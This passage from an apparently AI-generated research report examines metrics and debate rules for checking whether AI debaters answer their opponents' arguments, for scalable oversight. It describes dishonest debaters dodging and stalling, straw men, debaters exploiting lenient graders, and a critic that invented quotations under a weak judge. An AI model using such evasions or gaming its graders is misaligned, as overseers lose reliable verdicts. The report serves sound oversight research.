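Annotators labelled 200 pairs, each a claim and an earlier one, to test whether the scores match human judgments of repetition. The labels, in increasing order of repetition, were new, related, partly repeated and substantive repetition. The annotators agreed on 83% of the pairs, but the correlation between their labels and the cosine similarities was only 0.195. No pair ended up labelled "new", which probably made a strong correlation harder to find. The correlation was 0.255 for a second model, which reads both claims together instead of comparing two vectors.

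Lai also examined pairs from the most similar tenth. An AI model labelled 200 of them by the later claim's function, and a person checked 20 of the labels.

| Function of the later claim | Share of highly similar pairs |
|---|---|
| Extends or refines the earlier claim | 36.5% |
| Rebuts or responds to it | 35.0% |
| Restates it without adding anything | 28.5% |

Treating all these pairs as repetition would be wrong about seven times in ten, and treating them all as rebuttals would be wrong nearly as often. In one English debate, a speaker said that the quality of art "can be assessed objectively", and a teammate later said that it "can be evaluated objectively", which gave a similarity of 0.997. In an Arabic debate, a pair from speakers on opposite sides scored 0.953 because both said that legal expertise and international trust are no reason to exclude the poor.

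Another study of AI debates, *The Social Laboratory* (2025), measures how far two agents agree by the cosine similarity between their stances. That may work for final positions, but an argument and its rebuttal can also be very similar. For example, "The bridge is below its safety margin" and "The bridge is not below its safety margin" differ by one word.

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares agents' public and off-the-record statements using cosine similarity and a separate classifier that estimates whether one text entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. In a debate, such a classifier could separate a denial from a restatement. It would be less useful for undercuts. Saying that the safety margin was meant for lorries contradicts neither the claim that the bridge has cracks nor the claim that it should close, so the classifier would probably label it neutral,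 as it would a change of subject.

### Judged engagement and the effect of prompts

Lai had Gemini 3.5 Flash score 284 of the English and Chinese debates from 1 to 10 on four qualities, without telling it which models had taken part. One quality, engagement, was whether speakers addressed the other side and the unresolved points. This is the closest measure to the 2023 clash ratings for newer models, although an AI judge scored each debate as a whole and the debates had no right answer.

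In the ordinary debates, higher similarity went with lower scores for all four qualities in both languages. The strongest correlation, −0.29, was between similarity and how well the arguments developed in English. Across all 284 debates, each 0.01 increase in similarity went with a drop of 0.16 points for development and 0.10 points for the quality of the final arguments. Half of those debates used an extra prompt that told each speaker to introduce a new argument, example, mechanism, effect or trade-off. The prompt affected both similarity and quality, so it may explain part of this relationship.

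The next table shows how the scores changed when Lai added that prompt.

| Score | Change in English | Change in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-argument similarity | −0.023 | −0.020 |
| Development of arguments | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Engagement | +0.70 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Quality of final arguments | +0.76 | +0.27 (not significant) |

Similarity fell by about the same amount in both languages, but engagement clearly improved only in English. The single AI judge may have used the scale differently in Chinese. Even so, a researcher with only the similarity scores would have had no reason to expect this difference.

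Lai tried four more prompts on ten of the motions, in English and Chinese. Two only reworded or shortened the ordinary instructions. A stronger novelty prompt told speakers to silently review the whole debate and not to restate anything in it. It lowered similarity by 0.029 in English and 0.027 in Chinese. A "targeted-clash" prompt told speakers to identify the most important unresolved disagreement and offer at least one new reason, example or other consideration about it. It also lowered similarity in both languages, at least with the main embedding model.

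The targeted-clash result shows why similarity shouldn't stand in for responsiveness. The prompt told debaters to address the main disagreement, yet similarity fell, which would wrongly suggest less engagement if the prompt in fact worked. The prompt also asked for something new, which may explain the whole drop. Gemini didn't score these debates, so it is unknown whether the prompt improved engagement.

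### Six replies about the bridge

The argument for closing the bridge was, "Close the bridge. Inspectors found cracks in two cables, and one cracked cable puts it below the safety margin." It has nine distinct words if we leave out grammatical words and numbers and treat forms of the same word as one: close, bridge, inspector, find, crack, cable, put, safety and margin. The table shows how many of them each reply reuses.

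| Reply | Kind | Words reused |
|---|---|---|
| "So every bridge with a cracked cable must close, whatever its safety margin? The city would grind to a halt." | Straw man | 6 |
| "Only one cable has a crack. The other mark is a scratch." | Peripheral rebuttal | 2 |
| "Engineers calculated that margin for lorries, and the bridge now carries only bicycles." | Undercut | 2 |
| "Keep the bridge open, because ambulances have no other way to reach the hospital." | Attack on the conclusion | 1 |
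| "As I said at the start, this bridge is a much-loved landmark." | Repetition | 1 |
| "Engineers set that limit for lorries, and only bicycles cross now." | Undercut in fresh words | 0 |

The straw man ranks first and a good undercut ranks last. The two undercuts make the same point, but one reuses two words and the other reuses none. Zhang and colleagues' adoption count would have a similar problem, even though it covers a whole discussion and requires each word to appear at least twice. A debater who kept returning to the straw man would still appear to be taking up the points about cracks, cables and the safety margin.

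The uptake measure should do better with the second undercut, since a model may recognise that "that limit" refers to the safety margin. It would probably still give the straw man a high score, because the straw man is so obviously a reply to the argument. The remark about the landmark would score higher than random replies from debates about other subjects because it mentions a bridge. Its score should be lower if the alternatives come from the same debate, since the remark would fit almost anywhere there.

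Prior-argument similarity would probably be highest for the landmark remark, which repeats the speaker's own earlier claim, and fairly high for the straw man. It might be lowest for the fresh undercut, which would then look like a new argument unrelated to the old ones. None of the three measures can show that the point about the scratch is peripheral.

All of these measures have trouble detecting ignored arguments, as the Wikidata study did, because none starts from a list of the opponent's arguments. If the opponent makes three arguments and the debater answers only one in detail, the reply may still fit the previous turn very well and share many words with it. Adoption counts only the words that the other team took up, so it leaves out the points that team ignored.

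### Choosing which replies to read

These measures are more useful for comparing large groups of debates than for judging one. When Lai generated debates on ten of the motions three times, the average gap between Chinese and English reappeared every time, but the results for individual motions changed a lot. The motion with the largest gap in the first run, 0.102, had gaps of only 0.020 and 0.024 in the next two. A researcher could reasonably use an average to check whether a new prompt makes debaters repeat themselves more, if the debates are otherwise alike.

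These measures can also help people decide what to read. In *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026), the uptake measure helped select moments from tutoring sessions to show to tutors, and GPT-4 Turbo then filtered out mistakes. Debate passages could similarly be flagged for a person or a stronger model to check. A claim very close to one the same debater made earlier may be repetition, and a speech that fits no better after the opponent's turn than anywhere else may be a change of subject.

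This kind of screening would find some replies that miss the argument, but it couldn't show how common such replies are. It would overlook the straw man and might flag the fresh undercut, so the flagged passages would include some good replies and leave out some of the worst ones. To estimate an overall rate, a researcher would also need to label a random sample of the passages that the program didn't flag.

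Using these scores as training rewards would be riskier, because a debater could improve its scores without answering its opponent. A debater rewarded for uptake could begin every speech by rephrasing the opponent's case and then ignore it. One rewarded for low prior-argument similarity could change the subject every turn.

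## Measuring responsiveness by which arguments are answered

Someone has to list the arguments in a debate to find the ones a debater ignored. Judges of competitive debates do this by hand on a "flow sheet", a page divided into columns, one for each speech. They write the first speaker's arguments down the first column and each reply in the next column, beside the argument it answers. A blank space beside an argument means the other speaker didn't answer it, and judges in some styles of debating treat such "dropped" arguments as conceded.

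The 1 to 5 clash rating from 2023 reduced all this to one number. A flow sheet keeps the details, so two people who disagree about a debate can find the row where they disagree.

### Coverage and target accuracy

Suppose a debater gives four independent reasons for closing a bridge, and a neutral reader weights each by how much of the case depends on it. The opponent answers all but the first.

| Reason for closing the bridge | Weight | Reply |
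|---|---|---|
| Cracks in the cables put it below the safety margin. | 0.5 | None |
| The barriers are too low to stop a lorry going over the edge. | 0.3 | "The council raised them in March." |
| A repair crew is free only this month. | 0.1 | "The same crew is free in June." |
| The bridge needs repainting anyway. | 0.1 | "Painters can work while it stays open." |

Two figures can summarise a table like this. Both are new to this report and are modelled on two standard measures of a search engine: recall, the share of relevant documents that it finds, and precision, the share of the documents it finds that are relevant.

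Coverage corresponds to recall. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of argument *i*, and let *r*ᵢ be 1 if the argument gets a responsive reply and 0 if it doesn't. Then

coverage = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The debater answered three of the four reasons, so coverage is 75% if all reasons count equally. With the weights in the table, coverage is only 50%, because the debater didn't answer the most important reason.

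Target accuracy, which corresponds to precision, is the share of attacks that hit an argument the opponent actually made. In the table it is 100%. If the debater adds, "We can't shut every old bridge in the city over a bit of rust," it falls to 75%, because one attack in four now hits a straw man. Coverage doesn't change, since the point about the cracks still has no answer. But a careless scorer who entered the straw man in the first row, as an answer to the cracks, would raise coverage to 100%, with or without weights.

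A peripheral rebuttal, by contrast, lowers coverage but not target accuracy. If the debater had said, "Only one cable has a crack," target accuracy would have stayed at 100%, because the opponent did say that two cables were cracked. Only coverage would show that the rebuttal left the opponent's case unanswered. One cracked cable is enough to make the bridge unsafe.

Attacks on the conclusion need a separate rule. The need for ambulance access is an argument against closing the bridge whatever the reason for closing it, so a debater could get 100% coverage with a single sentence about ambulances. It seems better to give such an attack its own row and count it as an answer to a particular reason only if the debater explains why it outweighs that reason. Concessions count as answers, and the table should leave out arguments that the debater had no turn to answer.

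Weighted coverage can also hide differences between debaters. A debater who answered only the point about the cracks would score 50% too, though that reply may be more useful. Reporting the weight of the heaviest unanswered argument distinguishes the two debaters, since it is 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

### Listing arguments and comparing versions

Current language models seem to be good at listing arguments, at least in short essays. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash extract the main argument and the supporting arguments from thousands of opinion essays. One of the researchers checked its lists for 30 essays by human writers. All 30 main arguments and all 134 supporting arguments were in the text, and the researcher found no substantial supporting argument missing. However, people might notice more omissions if they wrote their own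 list before reading the model's.

Measuring target accuracy also requires comparing the claim a debater attacks with the claim the opponent made. Kim and colleagues tested a similar skill by asking whether two main arguments from the same debate were equivalent, overlapped strongly, overlapped weakly or differed. Two people labelled 100 pairs and agreed with a kappa of 0.61 on the four labels. Their kappa rose to 0.80 when the researchers merged the labels into two, counting equivalent and strongly overlapping arguments as the same and the rest as different. The model agreed with each person on 93% of the merged labels, but on 69% and 63% of the original ones.

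The merged labels would probably catch a crude straw man, such as a demand to close every old bridge. They might not catch one that stays close to the original wording, because strong overlap counts as a match. Schumann and colleagues found that readers also accept distortions more readily when they are close to the original, so the program and the judge could easily miss the same straw men.

### Pairing criticisms with replies in peer review

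Scientific peer review produces many written criticisms with written replies. For *APE*, Cheng, Bing and colleagues (2020) collected 4,764 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference, each with the authors' first rebuttal. Five professional annotators marked the arguments in both texts and paired each criticism with its reply. In a spot check, 98.4% of the sampled labels were right.

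The researchers then trained a program to do the same work. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Task | F1 |
|---|---|
| Find where each argument begins and ends | 0.71 |
| Decide whether two sentences belong to a criticism and its reply | 0.65 |
| Extract complete pairs | 0.30 |

The last score is low because errors compound. To extract a pair, the program must find the criticism, find the reply and connect them. If we treat the scores as probabilities, it should manage all three about 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.65 ≈ 33% of the time, which is close to the result. The program relied on BERT, so today's models would probably do much better, but a pipeline of several steps will still be less reliable than any single step.

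The annotators found 23,150 arguments in the reviews and 17,681 in the rebuttals. These counts can't be used to calculate the share of criticisms that authors answered, because one passage may answer several criticisms and Cheng and colleagues left out reviews that got no reply. In 5.5% of the review-rebuttal pairs, the annotators found nothing to match, usually because the authors had only thanked the reviewer and promised to use the suggestions.

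In *DISAPERE*, Kennard, O'Gorman and colleagues (2021) labelled a smaller set of 506 reviews and rebuttals in more detail. For every sentence of a rebuttal, graduate students in computer science selected the review sentences it responded to. They also recorded what the rebuttal sentence did, such as rejecting a criticism, conceding it or playing down its importance. About 85% of the rebuttal sentences responded to particular sentences in the review. A researcher could use these links to find dropped arguments, since a criticism that no rebuttal sentence links to has probably gone unanswered.

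Even trained annotators found this difficult. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.48 on what a sentence did and 0.51 on the simpler question of whether it agreed with the reviewer, disputed the point or did neither. One reason may be that authors often reinterpret a criticism to suit themselves. For example, a reviewer may call the experiments weak without asking for anything, and the authors may reply that they have now run the extra experiment the reviewer requested. That reply could be an excellent answer or a way to avoid admitting a flaw.

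Kennard and colleagues also tested two programs that ranked review sentences by how likely each was to be the one a rebuttal sentence answered. A traditional search method based on shared words did better than a neural model that compares meanings, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.60 against 0.50. A program would score 1 if it always ranked a correct sentence first, and 0.5 if the highest-ranked correct sentence always came second. Shared words evidently help, but not enough to identify the right sentence reliably. In Cheng and colleagues' data, a criticism and its reply had only 9.9% of their vocabulary in common.

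Authors want reviewers to see that they have dealt with every comment, so many number their replies or quote the criticism first. Annotators for Cheng and colleagues could match 65.5% of the reviews and rebuttals from the layout, without fully understanding the content. An AI debater with something to hide has no reason to make its replies this easy to match.

### Finding speeches that counter each other

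Orbach and colleagues (2020), in *Out of the Echo Chamber*, matched whole speeches instead of single arguments. A program was given a debate speech and a set of speeches arguing the opposite side of the same topic, and had to pick out the ones that directly countered it. The dataset contained 3,685 speeches. Some methods succeeded to a degree, but all did worse than human experts.

Topic and stance aren't enough to identify the right reply in this task, because every candidate is on the same topic and takes the opposing side. This makes the task a better test of responsiveness than picking a reply from a random set. But it gives only one result per speech, so a speech that counters three arguments and ignores a fourth can still count as a match.

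### Scoring every attack

Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, give a separate score to every possible attack in a debate. A model reads two arguments at a time and rates how strongly one undermines the other, from 0 to 1. The scores form an attack graph, in which arguments are points and attacks are arrows between them. A formula then calculates the strength *s* of each argument *j*:

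*s*ⱼ = (1 + *β* Σ *D*ₖⱼ*s*ₖ) / (1 + *α* Σ *W*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ)

*W*ᵢⱼ is how strongly argument *i* attacks *j*, and *D*ₖⱼ is how strongly argument *k* defends *j* by attacking its attackers. The constants *α* and *β* control how much attacks and defences matter. The calculation repeats until the strengths settle.

If the undercut that only bicycles now use the bridge attacks the argument about the cracks with full strength, then under the researchers' settings of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.6, the undercut scores 1 and the argument about the cracks scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If someone then shows that lorries still cross at night, the undercut falls to 0.5 and the argument about the cracks rises to (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.5), or about 1.07. An argument that nobody attacks or defends scores 1, so a dropped argument keeps its full strength, although one that is attacked and then defended can score slightly higher.

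Misra and colleagues compared six models on 300 AI-written debates. When the models read a whole debate and ranked its arguments directly, their rankings agreed poorly, with an average Kendall's τ of about 0.3 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). When the formula ranked the arguments from each model's attack scores, agreement rose to about 0.62. The higher agreement makes the results more reproducible, but it doesn't show that the rankings are correct.

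Misra and colleagues tested the attack scores on 152 points that writers for a debating website had paired with counterpoints. The intended counterpoint received an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for other arguments on the same page. It ranked as the strongest attack on its point only 23% of the time, and in the top five 67% of the time. A page had about 25 arguments on average, so random guessing would put the counterpoint first about 4% of the time. Some of the apparent mistakes may be correct rankings, since another argument on the page might be a stronger attack.

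In a further test on 5,717 online debates, the side the formula rated stronger was the one human voters found more convincing only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Misra and colleagues conclude that the formula measures how well arguments withstand attack, not how persuasive they are. That may be right, but a formula that measured nothing useful would give the same result. This test also used an older, smaller model to score the attacks.

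These graphs would need some changes before they could be used to find dropped arguments. The model rates whether two arguments conflict, regardless of which came first or whether one replied to the other. In one debate, some models gave almost every possible attack a score above zero, while others did so for little more than half. If nearly every argument is scored as attacking every other, none looks dropped. A researcher would have to keep only attacks from the other side's later speeches and choose a minimum score, and coverage would then depend on that minimum.

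### Grading one reply at a time

A grader can also read one reply and the turn before it and decide whether the reply is good enough. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested this. Debate systems argued with simulated users for up to five turns, and other systems graded their replies on four criteria. The criterion closest to responsiveness, "relation", was whether a reply was coherent with the conversation and took the opposite side to the user. This is a low standard, because "This bridge is a much-loved landmark" would probably pass as a reply to the argument about the cracks.

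Human experts judged the replies in 20 debates and found that 78% met the criterion. The table compares some of the graders with a baseline that passes every reply. The last column is a rough estimate calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bad replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.90 | About 25% |
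| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.90 | About 35% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 | About 45% |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning in several steps | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | About 60% |

The graders with the highest F1 missed most of the bad replies. The small Llama model caught more of them than the others in the table but scored below the baseline, because it also rejected a quarter of the good replies. F1 rewards leniency here because most replies were good. Reporting how many bad replies a grader catches and how many good ones it rejects would be more useful for oversight. Twenty debates of five turns would contain only about 22 bad replies, so these estimates are imprecise.

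Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. *DS@GT at Touché* (Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar, 2025) includes the prompt used for the GPT, Gemini and Claude graders. The prompt defined relation as whether the reply "responds specifically to the main issues or claims". That is closer to responsiveness than the experts' criterion, but it doesn't mention taking the opposite side.

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) gives an example of what this can lead to. A simulated user argued that photographs from space prove the Earth is round. The system replied that photographs alone may not be enough, but that measurements at sea and in the air also show the Earth is round. The official annotators failed the reply on all four criteria because it took the user's side, while all six model graders passed it on all four.

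The graders' scores were also closely correlated, especially between models from the same company. The average correlation was 0.84 between the two Claude models and 0.77 between the two GPT models. Taking the majority verdict of several models would therefore correct fewer mistakes than one might expect.

### What can distort the scores

Weighted coverage depends on who sets the weights. Debaters have an interest in giving low weights to arguments they didn't answer. A researcher could instead delete one argument at a time from a speech and see how much the judge's confidence changes, but this measures what the judge considers important. If the judge doesn't understand why the cracks matter, the argument about them will get a low weight, and a debater can ignore it without lowering their coverage much. In experiments with known answers, a person who has read the hidden text could set the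 weights before seeing any replies.

Mistakes in the list of arguments can be just as serious. If a program misses the argument about the cracks, which the debater in the earlier table left unanswered, coverage rises to 100%. If it splits the remark about repainting into three arguments, plain coverage rises from 75% to 83%, because the debater has answered five out of six. Weighted coverage stays the same if the three parts share the original weight. There may also be no single correct list. *Overview of Touché 2026* (2026) describes a new task in which systems predict whether a sentence would count as an argument under different annotation guidelines.

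A lenient grader overstates how many arguments debaters answer. Suppose a debater answers half of the opponent's arguments and gives irrelevant replies to the rest. If the grader passes 98% of good replies and 76% of bad ones, the rates estimated above for GPT-4.1, measured coverage would be about 87%. If a new debate rule then raised true coverage from 50% to 70%, measured coverage would rise only from 87% to 91%.

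The most worrying errors for oversight are those that the grader shares with the judge. If the same model does both jobs and accepts a fluent evasion as an answer when judging, it will probably do the same when grading. The debate would then end in a wrong verdict with a high coverage score, which would make the verdict look more trustworthy. Using a grader from another company should help, though the graders in the round-Earth example came from three companies and all made the same mistake.

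### Training debaters on the scores

Rewarding debaters for coverage alone would encourage bare denials, because the sorting procedure counts "the cables are fine" as a direct reply. A debater could deny all four reasons for closing the bridge in twenty words and score 100% for both coverage and target accuracy without telling the judge anything useful. The reward would also need to depend on evidence and factual accuracy.

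A debater rewarded only for target accuracy could make one safe attack and stop. If debaters competed on coverage, each could lower the other's score by raising many small arguments that take longer to answer than to make. Weights that add up to a fixed total would reduce this incentive, since ten trivial arguments together would count no more than one.

Training debaters on these scores would also encourage them to exploit the grader's mistakes. The mathematics critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 learned to invent quotations when its judge was weak, and a debater with a weak grader might learn phrases that only sound like answers. Using the scores to monitor debaters trained on a different reward is safer. If researchers do train on the scores, they should also have a separate grader, or human coders, score the debates without affecting the reward. A growing gap between the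 two sets of scores would show that the debater was exploiting the first grader.

### A validation study

Before relying on these scores, researchers need to know which dodges they detect and whether they help predict wrong verdicts. A suitable study would use debates about texts hidden from the judge, where the right answer is known and the judge can't check everything alone. Elasky and colleagues found that judges that can check a solution themselves may reach the same verdict however the debaters reply.

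The researchers would replace one reply in each of 2,000 debates with a planted one, the honest debater's in 1,000 and the dishonest debater's in the other 1,000. Each set of 1,000 planted replies would contain 300 direct replies and 100 of each of the seven kinds of miss, from peripheral rebuttals to silence. The planted speeches should be equally long and fluent, so a debater that is silent on an argument would fill the space with more of its own case.

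Two people would then code every exchange with the sorting procedure, without knowing what kind of reply it contained, which answer was right or how the program had scored it. They would write their own list of the opponent's arguments and set the weights before reading the reply. If both decided that a planted miss was an answer, the researchers would relabel it. At five minutes an exchange, the coding would take about 330 hours, while Kennard and colleagues' annotators spent more than 850 hours on peer reviews.

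Comparing the program's labels with the coders' would show how many arguments the program fails to identify, how often it rejects direct replies, and what share of each kind of miss it detects. With 200 examples of each kind of miss, the margin of error for each detection rate would be about seven percentage points.

A separate judge, either a person or a model unrelated to the grader, would decide each debate. Because replies are assigned to debates at random, the researchers could attribute a difference in verdicts to the replies. If misses by the honest debater raised the judge's error rate from 30% to 40%, the study would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the increase. The researchers could then check whether coverage predicts the judge's errors better than the speeches' length or similarity scores do.

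Researchers should analyse the dishonest debater's replies separately. A judge who notices that debater dodging should make fewer mistakes, while one who doesn't may make as many or more. If coverage falls in those debates but the judge's error rate does not, the program is detecting dodges that the judge misses, and a low score would be a good reason to have someone else review the debate.

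## Debate rules that make debaters answer

Debaters would gain less from an inattentive judge if the rules made it hard to dodge arguments. In late 2019 a team at OpenAI looked for such rules by having people debate tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

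At first the debaters could write whatever they liked. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the dishonest debater often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what that meant, then asked a new question to stall. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections still needed an answer. The debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

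### Following one disputed claim

The team's main remedy was to narrow the dispute in every round, as in the 2018 design. Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims and then objects to parts of the other's argument. The other debater either concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round. The judge decides the debate on the final round, which should concern something small enough to check.

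This makes it hard to change the subject, because the next round covers only the disputed objection. The option to concede also helps with peripheral rebuttals. If an opponent objects that one of the two marks on the bridge's cables is a scratch, the debater can concede the point and lose nothing.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, proposes fixes for two ways dishonest debaters can get around the rule. A debater can make claims that are each true but misleading together, so that no single claim is worth disputing. The opponent is therefore allowed to dispute whether the claims together support the answer. A debater can also keep steering the debate back to the same question. To discourage this, debaters lose a small part of their score each time they choose what to dispute next.

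The evidence for following one claim is the researchers' own experience of watching free debates fail and revising the rules. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, but they don't report how many objections debaters answered.

### Cross-examination

Narrowing the dispute exposed a problem with ambiguous words. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the second claim is true but the argument counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second claim is false. The debater can choose whichever meaning defeats the current objection and accuse the opponent of attacking a straw man.

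Barnes and colleagues use a similar example to explain their solution, cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, restored to the moment when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debaters later chose to dispute, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. The honest debater attacks the second claim if the copy's meaning excludes 5, and the inference if it includes 5. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge that they conflict. The questioning takes place outside the debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

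An evasive debater can refuse to commit to any meaning, but the opponent can show the judge that refusal too. The questioner can also cheat, because the rules allow about ten attempts at a question and let the questioner choose which answer to show. One odd reply could then make an honest debater look evasive. A commenter on the proposal adds that a question could be so obscure that two honest copies of the same debater would answer it differently.

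People can't be copied, so the team proposed debating in pairs. One partner leaves the room and later answers the question without knowing how the debate went. The team hadn't tried this when they wrote it up, but they found cross-examination promising in several physics debates. They also proved that, in theory, cross-examination extends what a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE and is probably much larger. None of these results measures how often debaters answered each other.

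### Quoting the claim, or restating it

A simpler rule is to make debaters quote the exact claim they are attacking. Barnes and colleagues let debaters number a piece of text and refer back to it, and told judges to trust that these references were accurate. Quotation prevents debaters from inventing an opposing view, but it does little to stop them from rebutting only minor claims, which they can also quote accurately. A strict version would also hinder undercuts aimed at unstated assumptions, which can't be quoted. Prasad and Nguyen's study of confidence used a quotation rule, but didn't compare debates with and without it.

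Under a more demanding rule, the debater summarises the opposing argument it wants to attack, and may criticise it only after the opponent has accepted or corrected the summary. This should catch distortions that stay close to the original wording, as well as innocent mistakes such as Patel's misreading of Kokotajlo.

An opponent could abuse the rule by rejecting every summary, or by using each correction to improve the original argument. It would help to limit the debater to two attempts, after which the judge would compare the last summary with the transcript. A 25-word summary also takes up a quarter of a 100-word turn, and the debater may still change the subject afterwards. Judges may not reward a fair summary either, since Younis's readers gave little credit for one. None of the oversight experiments described above compared debates with and without restatement.

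### Treating silence as agreement

A judge can discourage silence by treating a dropped argument as conceded. Barnes and colleagues used a version of this rule for objections. They told the judge that if a debate ended with no objection under challenge, the judge should assume that the conceded objections would probably have held up and that nobody had an obvious objection to anything else.

They suspected that this instruction was wrong, because a debater may concede a bad objection for tactical reasons. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning after conceding an objection, but only an 80% chance of winning if the objection decides the debate. The debater should concede, even though the objection is probably false. The judge would then be wrong to treat the concession as evidence that the objection is true.

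If judges treat unanswered arguments as conceded, debaters can also win by making more arguments than their opponents have time to answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a post by a former competitor in American policy debate, says that many competitive debaters read at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. At that speed, an eight-minute opening speech contains 2,400 words, enough for 60 arguments of 40 words each. A five-minute rebuttal contains 1,500 words, which leaves 25 words to answer each argument.

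Policy debate does have one rule that AI debate could borrow, which is that speakers may not introduce new arguments in their rebuttals. This stops them from saving their best point for a speech that nobody can answer, as AI critics in one recent project had learned to do, according to the post. In the comments, Ethan Elasky suggests a version for AI debate in which every argument must either appear in the first speech or respond directly to something new. This version would work best with a limit on the number of arguments, since otherwise debaters would fit as many as they could into the first speech.

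Another commenter, the former champion debater David Africa, thinks competitive debating teaches more about how debate fails than about how to make it work. He says speakers do whatever judges reward, including talking fast and misusing buzzwords. AI debaters trained on judges' verdicts would presumably do the same.

### Questions from the judge

Judges can also ask about an argument that a debater has ignored. This makes the argument harder to avoid, but only if the judge notices that it went unanswered. Showing the judge a list of unanswered arguments might help, just as keeping the question on screen helped listeners notice when a politician dodged it.

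Judges' questions can also distract a debater from the opponent. Debater B, for example, spent the last speech about Pashkov's arms sale on a quotation the judge had asked for. Michael and colleagues allowed questions in all their human debates, so their ratings can't show whether questions improved the replies. The OpenAI team's judges could also ask questions, but dishonest debaters still managed to evade.

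### Planning replies on a tree of attacks

Debaters sometimes fail to answer because they lose track of the argument. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a system built to address this. Before a debate, TreeDebater builds a tree for each of its main claims, with possible counterarguments branching from each argument. During the debate, it uses a second kind of tree to record which claims the other side has attacked, so it can find the attacks that still need an answer.

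The system also estimates how well an argument will survive the exchange:

*f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) − *γ* max *f*ₖ₋₁(*y*)

Here *f*₀ is an argument's initial score, *y* stands for each possible counterargument to *x*, *k* is the number of further replies considered, and *γ* reduces the weight of later replies. In a made-up example, *γ* is 0.8, an argument scores 0.8 and its best counterargument scores 0.6. If the debater has no answer, the argument's strength is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. An answer that scores 0.5 lowers the counterargument's strength to 0.2 and raises the argument's to 0.64.

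Listeners heard a debate up to a given point, then compared TreeDebater's speech with one from an earlier system. With DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, they preferred TreeDebater's speech 50% of the time and the other system's 20%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 45% and 28%. The advantage was smaller for rebuttals, the speeches most relevant to whether debaters answer the actual argument. Across both models, TreeDebater's rebuttals won 16 comparisons, tied 14 and lost 11.

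The listeners judged persuasiveness, which can conflict with responsiveness. Wang and colleagues found that both expert debaters and TreeDebater leave some points in the last speech unanswered and remind the audience of their own earlier claims. The earlier system spent more of its rebuttals answering the latest speech. Planning could therefore make a debater more convincing while it answers fewer of its opponent's points. One listener who preferred the other system's rebuttal complained that TreeDebater was "picking apart every detail" of its opponent's case.

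### Addressing a specific argument before revising

The clearest measurements come from cooperative debate, in which models share their answers and none is trying to win. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) identify two problems with the ordinary version. An agent may abandon a right answer because the others disagree, and one that is wrong may never be told what its mistake was.

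The TrueMAD method adds a step before each revision. Each of four agents writes separate advice to each of the other three about the recipient's reasoning. The advice may rebut, support or refine that reasoning, or ask a question. Each agent then reads the three messages it receives and decides whether to change its answer.

The main tests used the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 90 problems from a mathematics competition, 198 graduate-level science questions and 200 questions that invite common misconceptions. Another AI model scored each revised answer from 1 to 10 for "rebuttal precision". To score well, the answer had to address a specific argument or criticism, identify the exact error, explain why it was wrong and show how it affected the conclusion. Generic agreement, disagreement or summary scored low.

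The table gives the agents' average accuracy after the last round, followed by rebuttal precision.

| Method | Maths | Science | Misconceptions | Precision: maths | Precision: science | Precision: misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% | 3.16 | 3.86 | 3.84 |
| Ordinary debate, told to evaluate others' answers | 30.4% | 55.3% | 78.0% | 3.41 | 4.53 | 4.99 |
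| Extra notes for nobody in particular | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% | – | – | – |
| Extra criticism of own answer | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% | – | – | – |
| TrueMAD | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% | 3.82 | 4.86 | 5.42 |

TrueMAD raised average accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over ordinary debate, and the accuracy of the group's majority vote by 3.5 points. Bao and colleagues also added the advice to a version of debate where agents use different reasoning strategies. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points in that version, and rebuttal precision rose on all three sets of questions. On the mathematics problems, the method also helped two other models, including GPT-4.1-mini, which went from 62.9% to 67.3%.

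TrueMAD needs 12 extra messages before every revision, so some of the gain could come from extra computation. The third and fourth rows of the table show controls that use the same number of extra messages without directing them at another agent's reasoning. On average, TrueMAD was still 2.6 points more accurate than the first control and 3.2 points more accurate than the second. Bao and colleagues call this supporting rather than definitive evidence, because each method started from its own set of first answers.

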